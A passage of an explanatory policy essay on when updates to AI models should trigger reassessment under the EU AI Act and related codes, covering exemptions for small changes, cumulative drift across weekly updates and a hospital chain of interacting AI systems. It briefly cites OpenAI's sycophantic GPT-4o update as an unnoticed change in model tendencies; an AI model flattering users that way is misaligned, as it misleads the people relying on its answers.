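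The week of fine-tuning closely resembles OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Probably none of the general-purpose rules would have required a full assessment of that update, because it brought no obvious jump in dangerous abilities. The EU code counts a material change in a model's tendencies as a possible reason to reassess it, but OpenAI could not have measured that change before release without a sycophancy test. A company can base reassessment on an update's effects only if it runs at least a quick test on every update.

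### Should small changes be exempt?

A full assessment of every change would be impossible for some products. Cursor can release new weights every five hours. If each version needed even a one-day review, the company would have to update much less often or combine many changes in one release, which would make faults harder to trace. Reviewers would also spend most of their time on harmless edits. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose could turn many ordinary business users of general-purpose AI into providers of high-risk systems. Companies that would benefit from lighter duties, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the series containing Schnurr's paper, but the concern is reasonable.

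The objection is that each change can be too small to trigger a review while the total effect is large. As Claude Code's 25-word limit showed, even one line in a prompt can matter. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are bad in some way, and each weekly update raises that rate by a factor of 1.03. After 26 updates the rate is

10% × 1.03²⁶ ≈ 21.6%

Comparing each update with the previous one would hardly help. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise, from 10% to 10.3%, at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would need about 159,000 answers from each version. Comparing the latest version with the one from six months earlier would take only about 150 answers from each. A rule can therefore exempt small updates from full assessment and still catch their combined effect, if the company regularly compares the current version with the last one it fully assessed. Anthropic's six-month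 trigger and the code's six-monthly reports both provide regular opportunities for this comparison. A sudden fault could still do harm for months before the next comparison, so each update also needs a short test for large changes.

Changes can also add up across several companies' products. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery. A second uses the rating to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its ratings for elderly patients become more accurate. But if more of those patients now count as low-risk, the third system will wait longer before warning nurses, although nobody has changed it or tested it with the new ratings.

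Under the Act, no company has made a substantial modification, and each may know little about the others' products. The hospital is better placed to find the problem, because it can run records from past patients through the whole chain before accepting the update.
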